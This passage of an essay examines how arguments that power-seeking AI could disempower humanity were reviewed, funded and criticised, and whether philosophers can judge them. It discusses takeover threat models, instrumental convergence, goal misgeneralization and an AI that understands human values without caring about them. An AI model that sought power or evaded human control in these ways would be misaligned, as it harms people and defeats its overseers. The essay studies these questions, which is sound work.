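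We have only the part of the letter that Thorstad chose to quote. The editor also thought that little of the material was philosophy of computer science, so the journal may have rejected the paper partly because it was a poor fit. Many good philosophy journals reject over 90% of what they receive, so one rejection normally means very little. But Thorstad says that leading journals most often reject his papers criticising effective altruism for the same reason: referees or editors think the views he attacks are too poor to deserve a reply.

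If so, an argument's absence from journals is weaker evidence against it than Thorstad's 2023 post suggests. An editor who won't publish criticism of an argument, for fear of making it respectable, is unlikely to give a defence of it a fair reading. It is unreasonable to tell effective altruists to submit their work to specialists if those specialists have already dismissed the subject.

Other editors have been more welcoming. *Minds and Machines* published Bostrom's 2012 paper on instrumental convergence, and *Philosophical Studies* has published both Gallow's work on random desires and Thorstad's criticism of the singularity hypothesis. Thorstad's work on the theorems also reached readers without that editor's help, as a working paper that the Global Priorities Institute issued in November 2024. His 2026 paper covers much of the same material. As with Carlsmith's report, people could use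 or dispute the working paper before a journal had approved it.

Some fields have rules that exclude this kind of work regardless of its quality. Noy and his father argue that leading economics journals want either precise causal estimates from large datasets or mathematically sophisticated theory. Research on the distant future has to draw on forecasts, history and interviews, so it rarely qualifies. Noy says economists have written far more about AI since 2022, but that little of the speculative work has reached the top journals. Davidson's report on explosive growth would face the same obstacle, even if economists found no mistake in it.

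### From report to chapter

Carlsmith's argument eventually appeared in an academic book, as the chapter "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025). The book is an Oxford University Press collection about longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Thorstad, one of the book's editors, had earlier said that such work needed academic publication. Carlsmith had announced the chapter in March 2023, three months before Thorstad published that complaint.

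The book's announcement called it the first peer-reviewed edited volume on longtermism. According to Oxford University Press, outside reviewers comment on a book proposal, the proposer may have to revise it, and the same or new reviewers may read it again. The proposal then goes to the Delegates' Meeting, where representatives of different disciplines decide whether the press should publish the book. A guide for university presses, *The AE's Choices about Why, When, and How to Conduct Peer Review*, recommends that reviewers also read the finished manuscript if the press offered a contract based on a proposal.

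This was real scrutiny because these reviewers could have rejected the work, which the foundation's reviewers could not. But it differs from journal review, since reviewers of a proposal judge whether a collection is worth publishing, and reviewers of a 31-chapter manuscript can't give each chapter the attention that a journal's referees give one article. It is unclear from the announcement whether specialists reviewed Carlsmith's chapter separately or whether they knew who had written it. Anonymity would have been hard to arrange because the report was already famous in the field.

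The argument changed little between the 2021 version and the book. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith 2023), Carlsmith says the new version is less than half as long as the 2021 one. It keeps the six premises, and Thorstad describes the 2021 version as only slightly expanded by comparison. The chapter gives the overall risk as "greater than 10%", a figure that dates from Carlsmith's note of May 2022, so the book's reviewers can't have been responsible for it.

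The chapter's conclusion relies less on numbers than the report does. Carlsmith thinks it "more likely than not" that powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable in his lifetime. He calls it "quite plausible" that they will be hard to control, and "plausible" that people will deploy them anyway and fail to contain the damage. Open Philanthropy had asked its reviewers to avoid this kind of wording. Academic readers may be more comfortable with it, but it makes it harder to see where someone disagrees.

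The chapter also still relied on instrumental convergence after review. Thorstad had questioned this reliance in 2021, and his 2026 paper criticises the chapter for it. His criticism is consistent with his role as an editor, since editors and reviewers often recommend work they disagree with because they think other people should read it and reply. The chapter's publication by a leading press therefore shows only that some academics found the argument worth discussing, though the editor who rejected Thorstad's paper evidently did not.

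By 2025, most of the discussion had already happened. In *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find*, a reader of the collection noticed that many of its best essays had first appeared as online papers and forum posts, and suspected that such a book was mainly meant to make the field respectable enough for young academics to build careers in it.

### Who paid whom

Open Philanthropy employed the power-seeking report's author, published the report, chose and paid the reviewers, and funded much of the field whose importance the report defended. Journals keep most of these roles separate.

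Paying reviewers is not suspicious in itself. Journals usually don't pay referees, but book publishers often do. UCL Press's *Peer review*, for example, says the press offers all its reviewers a fee, which depends on how much they have to read and how quickly. The difference from philanthropy-funded reports is that an academic press can still reject a book after paying for the reviews, and usually has many others to publish instead.

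The critics' funding often came from the same source as the reports' funding. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of the Global Priorities Institute, where Thorstad and Tarsney both worked. All three editors of *Essays on Longtermism* had links to the institute. Greaves was its founding director, and Schweitzer Online, a bookseller, lists Barrett and Thorstad as senior research affiliates. Oxford University Press was independent of Open Philanthropy, but the editors were not wholly independent of it. The library record names the University of Oxford as the book's funder.

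Open Philanthropy has also funded the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement on extinction that Wallace signed. In 2023 the center ran a fellowship that paid philosophers to work on AI safety for several months. Gallow was a fellow, as were Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, whose paper on language models Thorstad uses against Carlsmith. Some of the best-known philosophical criticism of the argument therefore comes from people whom AI safety donors have supported.

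Thorstad thinks money can distort research in three ways. It can make a subject look more respectable than it is, for instance when donors pay for an institute at a famous university. It can draw researchers to subjects they would otherwise have ignored. And it can favour certain opinions, either because researchers try to please donors or because donors reward people who already agree with them. If one philosopher in ten is worried about AI and a foundation hires only from that tenth, the public will get a false impression of what philosophers think, even if everyone it hires is sincere.

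The second kind of distortion has almost certainly happened. Philosophers have written much more about AI takeover than they would have without these institutes and fellowships, as the donors intended. The number of papers on the subject is therefore weak evidence of how important philosophers in general consider it. There is less evidence that the funding led philosophers to agree with the donors. The institute employed Thorstad while he criticised ideas it was known for, and the superforecasters whom the foundation paid gave an estimate well below Carlsmith's. One effective altruist praised the institute for employing Thorstad, but complained that there was little point in inviting criticism if people mostly ignored it.

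### What a payment tells a reader

A source of funding can be a good reason to trust someone's word less, but it can't make an argument invalid. Carlsmith's claim that six conditional probabilities multiply to about 5% is equally correct and easy to check whoever paid for it. Many of the probabilities, however, rest on his personal judgment, which readers can't check in the same way, so possible bias matters most there.

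Fees and friendship can make reviewers' praise less informative without weakening their criticism, as an invented example shows. Suppose a report has a 50% chance of being sound, and an unbiased reviewer would praise 80% of sound reports and 20% of unsound ones. Praise should then raise the chance that the report is sound to 80%, and criticism should lower it to 20%. If fees and friendship turn half of all critical reviews into favourable ones, reviewers will praise 90% of sound reports and 60% of unsound ones. Praise should then raise the chance only to 60%, while criticism should still lower it to 20%.

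A critical review should still lower the probability that the report is sound to 20%, as an unbiased one would, because the pressure has removed half of the criticism from sound and unsound reports alike. If commissioned reviewing works roughly like this, readers should discount Garfinkel's praise of the power-seeking report but give full weight to his objections and Thorstad's.

Researchers who are independent of donors can still face pressure over their conclusions. In a paper on existential risk, Thorstad wrote that once certain mistakes were corrected, the value of reducing such risks would be "far from astronomical" under many assumptions. An anonymous referee, whose opinion no foundation had paid for, complained that this was too weak. In the published version, Thorstad claims instead that, under many assumptions, efforts to help people in the near term will be more valuable than efforts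 to improve the distant future. He made the change because that was what his audience wanted to discuss. Readers of the journal would not have known about the referee's complaint if he hadn't described it.

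## Are philosophers outside machine learning entitled to judge these reports?

A critic can be independent of every donor and still know too little to judge a report. Thorstad, Gallow, Tarsney and Wallace don't build AI systems for a living, so a defender of the reports might tell them to leave the subject to people who do. The defender would be accusing them of what philosophers call *epistemic trespassing*, judging questions in a field where one lacks the relevant evidence or skills.

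### Ballantyne's account

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2018) describes trespassers as people who can make good judgments in one field but pass judgment in another where they can't. One of its examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Vitamin manufacturers paid for his campaign. Philosophers trespass too. Reviewers of Colin McGinn's 2011 book on disgust complained that he had ignored the scientific research on the subject.

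For Ballantyne, experts need enough evidence to answer their field's questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A field is a set of questions, sometimes a very narrow one, and job titles don't settle who is an expert in it. A philosopher who had spent years studying experiments on goal misgeneralization might be an expert on that subject, while a professor of machine learning who had never worked on it might not. Ballantyne objects to people holding confident opinions on subjects they don't know well, but not to their investigating those subjects.

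Trespassing is easy to miss when a question is *hybridized*, meaning that it needs evidence or skills from two or more fields. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. The chance of an AI takeover is at least as mixed a question, and nobody is an expert in all the fields it involves. Machine learning is relevant to how training shapes a system, decision theory to what an agent with given goals would do, politics and economics to how governments and companies would respond, and ethics to how bad the outcome would be.

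Ballantyne thinks people facing such a question should usually either acquire the missing expertise or limit themselves to narrower questions. When scientists claimed to have shown that free will is an illusion, for example, the philosopher Al Mele learned enough of the science to assess the claim. Experts can also make conditional claims of the form "if the other field shows this, then that follows", which Ballantyne counts as part of the expert's own field.

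He considers three defences that a trespasser might offer, and thinks each rarely works. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute. This is a good reason for ignoring astrologers, but a philosopher would need to know a fair amount about machine learning before dismissing it. Another is that evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the matter, but then it is hard to explain why well-informed people are still arguing.

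Philosophers' most likely defence is that careful reasoning is useful everywhere, so their skills transfer. Psychologists have found that skills sometimes transfer. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys who had learned how water bends light adapted faster than others when researchers moved an underwater target to a new depth. But transfer often fails when the setting changes. Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling food in the street couldn't do similar sums on paper at school.

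People also apply skills to problems they don't suit. Researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number, and one boy who answered 36 explained that this was what you do in problems like that. Decision theorists could make a similar mistake by assuming that every trained system is an agent that has goals and chooses the best way to achieve them. Thorstad mentions that this assumption may not be obvious, but doesn't pursue it.

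One of Ballantyne's footnotes is more encouraging for the critics. Socrates questioned politicians, poets and craftsmen until they contradicted themselves, and Ballantyne says that recognising an inconsistency "may not require any trespassing". Finding a bad inference is a closely related skill, because the critic shows that someone could consistently accept all the premises and reject the conclusion.

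### Other views of what goes wrong

DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, argues that trespassing is wrong because it abuses an expert's authority and neglects the vulnerability of novices, who can't tell that the expert is speaking outside their field. If so, the audience matters a great deal. Researchers at a machine-learning workshop would soon correct a philosopher's mistaken doubt about training methods, but legislators who heard the same doubt from an Oxford researcher might believe it.

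The same concern applies to the foundation's reports, which reached donors and policymakers as well as specialists. Caveats may not be enough to protect such readers. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that witnesses in court can't avoid trespassing just by saying that they aren't speaking as experts. Readers of a report may likewise remember "5%" and forget the pages of qualifications around it.

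Jamie Watson, a philosopher who also advises hospitals on ethics, thinks Ballantyne is too suspicious of people who cross boundaries between fields. Fields overlap, and Watson holds that experts have authority in a neighbouring field to the extent that their own training makes them competent there. For example, the blood specialist in charge of a patient may reasonably reject a cancer specialist's recommendation of a bone-marrow transplant, knowing that the patient can't get the nutrition it requires. A hospital's lawyer can speak with authority about the legal criteria for brain death, but not about the settings on a ventilator.

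On this view, Gallow and Tarsney's work is close to that of the researchers who prove power-seeking theorems, because decision theory and reinforcement learning theory both study how agents maximise expected value. It is much less close to the work of the engineers who choose the training data for language models.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, agree that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but think they must also know how to defer and to whom. This involves taking the existing debate very seriously and being suitably cautious about dissenting from it. Levy and Varley consider this know-how largely a product of long experience in a field. A philosopher might, for instance, accurately describe an experiment on a key-collecting agent without knowing whether specialists regard it as evidence about language models or only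 as a convenient illustration.

The economist Noah Smith raises a more basic objection in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, where he asks who decides where one field ends and another begins. Ballantyne treats the biologist Richard Dawkins as a trespasser on the philosophy of religion, but Dawkins had been writing mainly about religion for at least a decade. Readers also told Smith that many scholars of religious studies regard philosophers of religion as the trespassers.

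Smith points out that experts mostly certify one another. Outsiders can check chemists' expertise because chemists reliably make useful things happen with chemicals, but philosophy and literature have no such test. A group can therefore occupy a subject without much expertise, which Smith calls "squatting". He accuses string theorists of doing this for years by promising experimental tests that never came.

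This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to leave the subject of AI takeover to experts. Machine-learning researchers pass Smith's test when they build systems that work, but building a system doesn't show that they can predict whether it would overthrow a government. Specialists in AI risk mostly certify one another, and so do philosophers. Smith also thinks outsiders bring fresh ideas. He cites a study in which roofers, carpenters and inline skaters tried to solve the problem of workers who won't wear uncomfortable safety equipment. Each group had more novel ideas for the other groups than for its own, though a novel idea may still be wrong.

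Experts may even have a duty to trespass on other fields in an emergency. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that experts in other fields, who should normally defer about vaccination, might have been obliged to act quite differently over the coronavirus. AI takeover is more like the coronavirus than like vaccination, because there is no settled body of research to defer to. This would justify philosophers in speaking up, though it wouldn't justify confidence in what they say.

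### The criticisms, claim by claim

A single review can contain claims that require different kinds of knowledge, so whether philosophers are entitled to judge the reports depends on the claim. The table lists six claims by Thorstad, Gallow, Tarsney and Wallace, with an assessment of whether training in philosophy is enough to support each.

| What the claim requires | The claim | Is philosophical training enough? |
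|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an inference is valid | Thorstad: power could be useful to an agent that would not pursue it | Yes |
| Clarifying a concept | Thorstad: "power" in Turner and colleagues' theorem need not mean power over people | Yes |
| Interpreting a theorem | Gallow: even random desires give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe | Yes, with the mathematics, but only for random desires |
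| Using probabilities | Tarsney: a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is ample reason to worry | Yes, as a claim about what follows from 50% |
| Judging whether a training method is feasible | Wallace: developers won't teach an APS system its goals with anything as crude as training data | No |
| Predicting the pace of progress | Wallace: APS systems have a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070 | No |

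Philosophers may be better qualified than engineers to make two of Thorstad's claims, neither of which requires experience training neural networks. The first is that few versions of the argument discuss at any length what "power" means. The second is that the theorem's definition of power matches none of the three senses of disempowerment that Bales distinguishes.

Gallow and Tarsney stay within their expertise by making conditional claims about agents with random goals. These claims apply to real AI only if their conditions hold. The mathematics can't establish that, so a philosopher who draws conclusions about actual systems needs evidence about how those systems learn.

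Wallace's claim about training data is harder to classify. He suspected that nobody could make a system plan well without coming to understand how its goals work. This is a prediction about what engineers would discover, and in what order, but it sounds like a point about the concepts of planning and having goals, which a philosopher might be able to settle by thinking. His doctorate in physics doesn't help him much here, because physics explains little about how a neural network acquires goals. Philosophers are probably most likely to overstep their expertise when an empirical claim looks like a conceptual one.

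Thorstad's conclusions suggest that philosophers will eventually need knowledge from outside their field. In his 2026 paper he says that a better version of the argument would probably need assumptions about how AI systems are designed, how well they can learn, and what environments they train in. His criticism of the present argument requires little knowledge of these things, but a philosopher would need a good deal of it to repair the argument or to show that nobody could.

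### What a conversation with a language model can show

Thorstad's conversations with GPT-4o contain both kinds of claim. Anyone can see that the model refused to give everybody tumours, and Thorstad invites readers to try the question about keys and chests on any model they like.

A philosopher is entitled to cite the refusal as evidence against the assumption that an advanced system would take badly worded requests literally, because one system that doesn't is enough to put the assumption in doubt.

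Thorstad goes further when he says that misgeneralization becomes less likely, "much as it does in humans", as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments. This is a claim about the effects of training, and neither his conversations nor his background in philosophy can support it. To test it, researchers would have to put systems of different abilities in situations unlike their training and count how often each pursued the wrong goal.

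Even interpreting the refusal takes some technical knowledge. Someone who didn't know that developers train chatbots to give answers people approve of might take the refusal as a frank statement of the system's motives.

Philosophers also have their own reason for caution. They have long discussed the *amoralist*, a person who knows what morality requires but doesn't care. An AI system might likewise understand human values very well without being moved by them, and we don't need to know anything about neural networks to see this. Thorstad writes that GPT-4o understood that it shouldn't cure cancer whatever the consequences, and "responded to competing aims" such as saving lives, but it responded only in words. Knowing more philosophy would have helped here as much as knowing more computer science.

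### Forecasting when APS systems become possible

Philosophers can help with this forecast by defining an APS system more precisely, as Thorstad asked Carlsmith to do. But how soon somebody will build one depends on chips, budgets and algorithms, which philosophical training doesn't cover.

Technical knowledge may have helped reviewers judge Carlsmith's timelines premise, even though it did not predict their overall estimates. The four philosophers gave the premise probabilities ranging from 10% to 75%, despite their shared training. Among the reviewers with technical jobs, Neel Nanda gave 65%, the software engineer gave 90%, and the computer scientist apparently gave more than 99%, though that review is ambiguous. The rapid progress since 2021 makes the higher figures look better. But three technical reviewers are too few to be sure that their knowledge helped, and two of the philosophers,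 Thorstad and Levinstein, gave 75%, which was higher than Nanda's figure.

Technical training is not enough by itself. Cotra studied computer science, but her most serious error was about algorithms, the part of the forecast closest to her training.

A philosopher who doesn't want to forecast technology can still answer Carlsmith's later questions, because each premise assumes the earlier ones are true. Wallace's answers imply a 17% chance of disempowerment if APS systems arrive. That figure has held up much better than his overall 2% and is probably more useful to readers today, though it still depends on technical judgments, including his 30% for the difficulty of alignment.

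### The same test for the reports' authors

Carlsmith also trained as a philosopher, so the same distinction applies to his claims. He is as well qualified as anybody to multiply conditional probabilities, to say what would count as an existential catastrophe, and to argue that a system which plans and understands its situation could notice that power is useful. But he also gave 40% to the premise that alignment is difficult, which Thorstad put at 0.1%. Both estimates depend on what training methods can do, so if Thorstad was outside his expertise in making his, Carlsmith was too.

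Ballantyne allows trespassers what he calls an "easement". If a colleague from the other field tests a trespasser's answer and thinks it sounds right, the trespasser's view becomes more reasonable. Carlsmith has a fairly good claim to an easement, because the reviewers of his report included several people who worked on AI, and he replied to some of them in detail.

But Ballantyne also asks how trespassers can know that their colleagues' views represent the field when they don't know the field themselves. This was a problem for Carlsmith, since he mostly talked to people who were already concerned about AI, and hardly any mainstream machine-learning researchers reviewed his report. Gallow may have had a similar advantage and problem during his fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, which had already taken a side.

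Davidson trained in physics and philosophy, but he built models of economic growth for his reports. That doesn't make the models wrong, and economists can check them, but critics who question Thorstad's right to discuss AI should also question Davidson's right to discuss economics.

Computer scientists can also stray into philosophy. The journal editor who rejected Thorstad's paper on the theorems complained of computer scientists doing bad philosophy of mind. Turner and colleagues are experts on the mathematics of reinforcement learning, but that gives them no special authority on whether "power", as they define it, is what people fear an AI might take from them. Researchers who describe a trained system as wanting something, or as deceiving its developers, are also using concepts that philosophers have long studied. The editor's complaint may well be fair, but if so, the debate needs philosophers,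 and refusing to publish their criticisms is unlikely to improve it.

### Finding a gap and asserting a low probability

Critics who say that an argument fails may mean that a step doesn't follow as it stands, that nobody has found a way to support that step, or that the conclusion is very probably false. A careful reader can often establish the first from the text alone. Establishing the second requires knowing what other people have written, and establishing the third requires knowing the subject.

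In 1993, a mathematician checking Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem found a gap in it. The theorem was still true, and by 1994 Wiles and a former student had repaired the proof. Finding the gap took an expert because the argument was extremely technical. In less technical arguments, a common mistake is for an outsider to report a gap where specialists see a step too familiar to spell out.

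In his 2026 paper, Thorstad mostly keeps to claims he can support. He says that his targets represent "many, though perhaps not all" arguments for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and concludes that the leading arguments don't establish it. He comes closer to overstepping his expertise when he says that no known example of misgeneralization comes close to the degree the argument needs. This may be true, but it is a claim about a large and fast-growing experimental literature. The 0.1% figure he gave in 2021 went much further beyond his expertise.

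How much further depends on the starting probability. Suppose someone starts with a probability for Carlsmith's premise about alignment difficulty and revises it in response to evidence. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the premise were true than if it were false, or the reverse if it counts against the premise. The table gives the strength needed to reach each man's figure.

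| Starting probability | To reach Carlsmith's 40% | To reach Thorstad's 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 to 1 against the premise | 999 to 1 against |
| 1% | 66 to 1 in favour | 10 to 1 against |

Someone who starts undecided needs almost no evidence to reach Carlsmith's 40%, but overwhelming evidence to reach Thorstad's 0.1%. Someone who starts at 1% needs considerably more evidence to agree with Carlsmith than with Thorstad. So the lower number doesn't always require more expertise, but it does for a person who starts with no particular view about alignment, as outsiders to machine learning often do. Thorstad could reply that he starts much lower because the whole scenario is extraordinary. That might explain a low starting figure for a takeover, but the premise is only about how hard a piece of engineering would be, and philosophical training gives no special insight into that.

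Cotra's forecast shows that finding a gap takes much less knowledge than working out how it affects the conclusion. A philosopher with no technical training could have raised the good question of why a study of image recognition should be evidence about progress towards transformative AI. But the answer might have made Cotra's timeline longer or shorter, and a philosopher who inferred from the gap that transformative AI must be further away would have been wrong.

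### Do credentials matter once the argument is on the page?

If Carlsmith's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, a first-year student can point this out as well as a machine-learning professor can, because anyone can check the objection. Saying that Thorstad lacks the right degree would not answer his distinction between finding power useful and pursuing it.

Ballantyne gives the example of a mechanic who knows a quick test and a slow test for an engine fault, both fairly reliable. If the quick test finds nothing wrong, the mechanic can sensibly skip the slow one. Similarly, a reader who finds a fatal error in an argument's logic can reject the argument without studying the experiments behind its premises. However, the reader has then tested only the argument, and there is no quick test for whether AI systems would seek power.

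Credentials matter more where readers have to take something on trust. An outsider can check Carlsmith's logic, as Open Philanthropy intended. But a reader who knows nothing about machine learning can't tell whether his hide-and-seek example is typical of trained systems or one of a few striking cases, and the report may not include the evidence needed to decide. Ballantyne points out that advice such as "consider both sides" doesn't help much, because people who lack background knowledge often can't work out what the other side would say.

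Readers who don't know the research have to trust critics too. When Thorstad says that examples of misgeneralization come mostly from very simple systems, these readers are trusting him to have looked widely enough. Training in philosophy doesn't guarantee that he has, so his reputation as a philosopher shouldn't reassure them much. They would have better reason to trust his claim if people who run such experiments had read his paper and failed to produce counterexamples.

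### Deferring to experts who disagree

Perhaps philosophers should leave the technical premises to machine-learning researchers, just as most of us defer to other specialists. We defer to economists about trade partly because many able economists have spent decades criticising each other's work.

Machine-learning researchers are able and numerous, but they are divided about takeover. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues (Bengio, Cohen et al. 2025) warn that AI agents could cause an irreversible loss of human control, and argue that the danger comes from current training methods. Thorstad acknowledges that other leading researchers have signed statements of concern. But the academic computer scientist who reviewed Carlsmith's report put the risk below 0.001%, and the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think all such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy.

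The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested five signs a novice could use when experts disagree: how well each side answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with it, what people who assess experts think of it, what interests might bias it, and how often it has been right before. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that these signs are least useful when we most need them. A skilled debater can sound convincing and still be wrong. Agreement among many experts means more if they reached their views independently, but judging that takes detailed knowledge of the field, because good scientists routinely rely on each other.

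Levy's doubts apply strongly to AI. Both sides have fluent, well-informed speakers. Many signatures on a statement of concern might reflect many separate judgments, or the influence of a few famous people. Employees of AI companies have a financial interest in the technology, while some safety researchers depend on donors who fear it. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI takeovers.

But philosophers can make progress without solving the whole technical problem. Levy suggests in a footnote that choosing between experts' answers may take less expertise than answering from scratch, since one can build on what the experts agree about. For instance, Carlsmith and Thorstad both accept that developers sometimes reward the wrong thing and that systems sometimes learn the wrong goal, but they disagree about how serious these faults will become. A philosopher could take the points they agree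 on from the technical literature and concentrate on assessing each side's argument about severity.

Philosophers could also work on how to combine the experts' estimates, which is a question in formal epistemology. Suppose half the experts put the risk at 10% and half put it at 0.001%. The ordinary average is about 5%, while the geometric average (the square root of their product) is 0.1%. Someone who defers to the experts still has to choose between these answers, which differ by a factor of fifty, and machine-learning researchers have no special training in making that choice.

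Deferring to machine-learning researchers makes most sense for the premise about alignment difficulty, which is closest to what they study. It makes much less sense for the premise about disempowerment, because whether damage by AI systems would grow until people lost control depends partly on what the systems could do and partly on how armies, governments and companies would react. A machine-learning researcher who estimates that probability has only part of the necessary expertise, as Carlsmith and Thorstad did when they gave their estimates.
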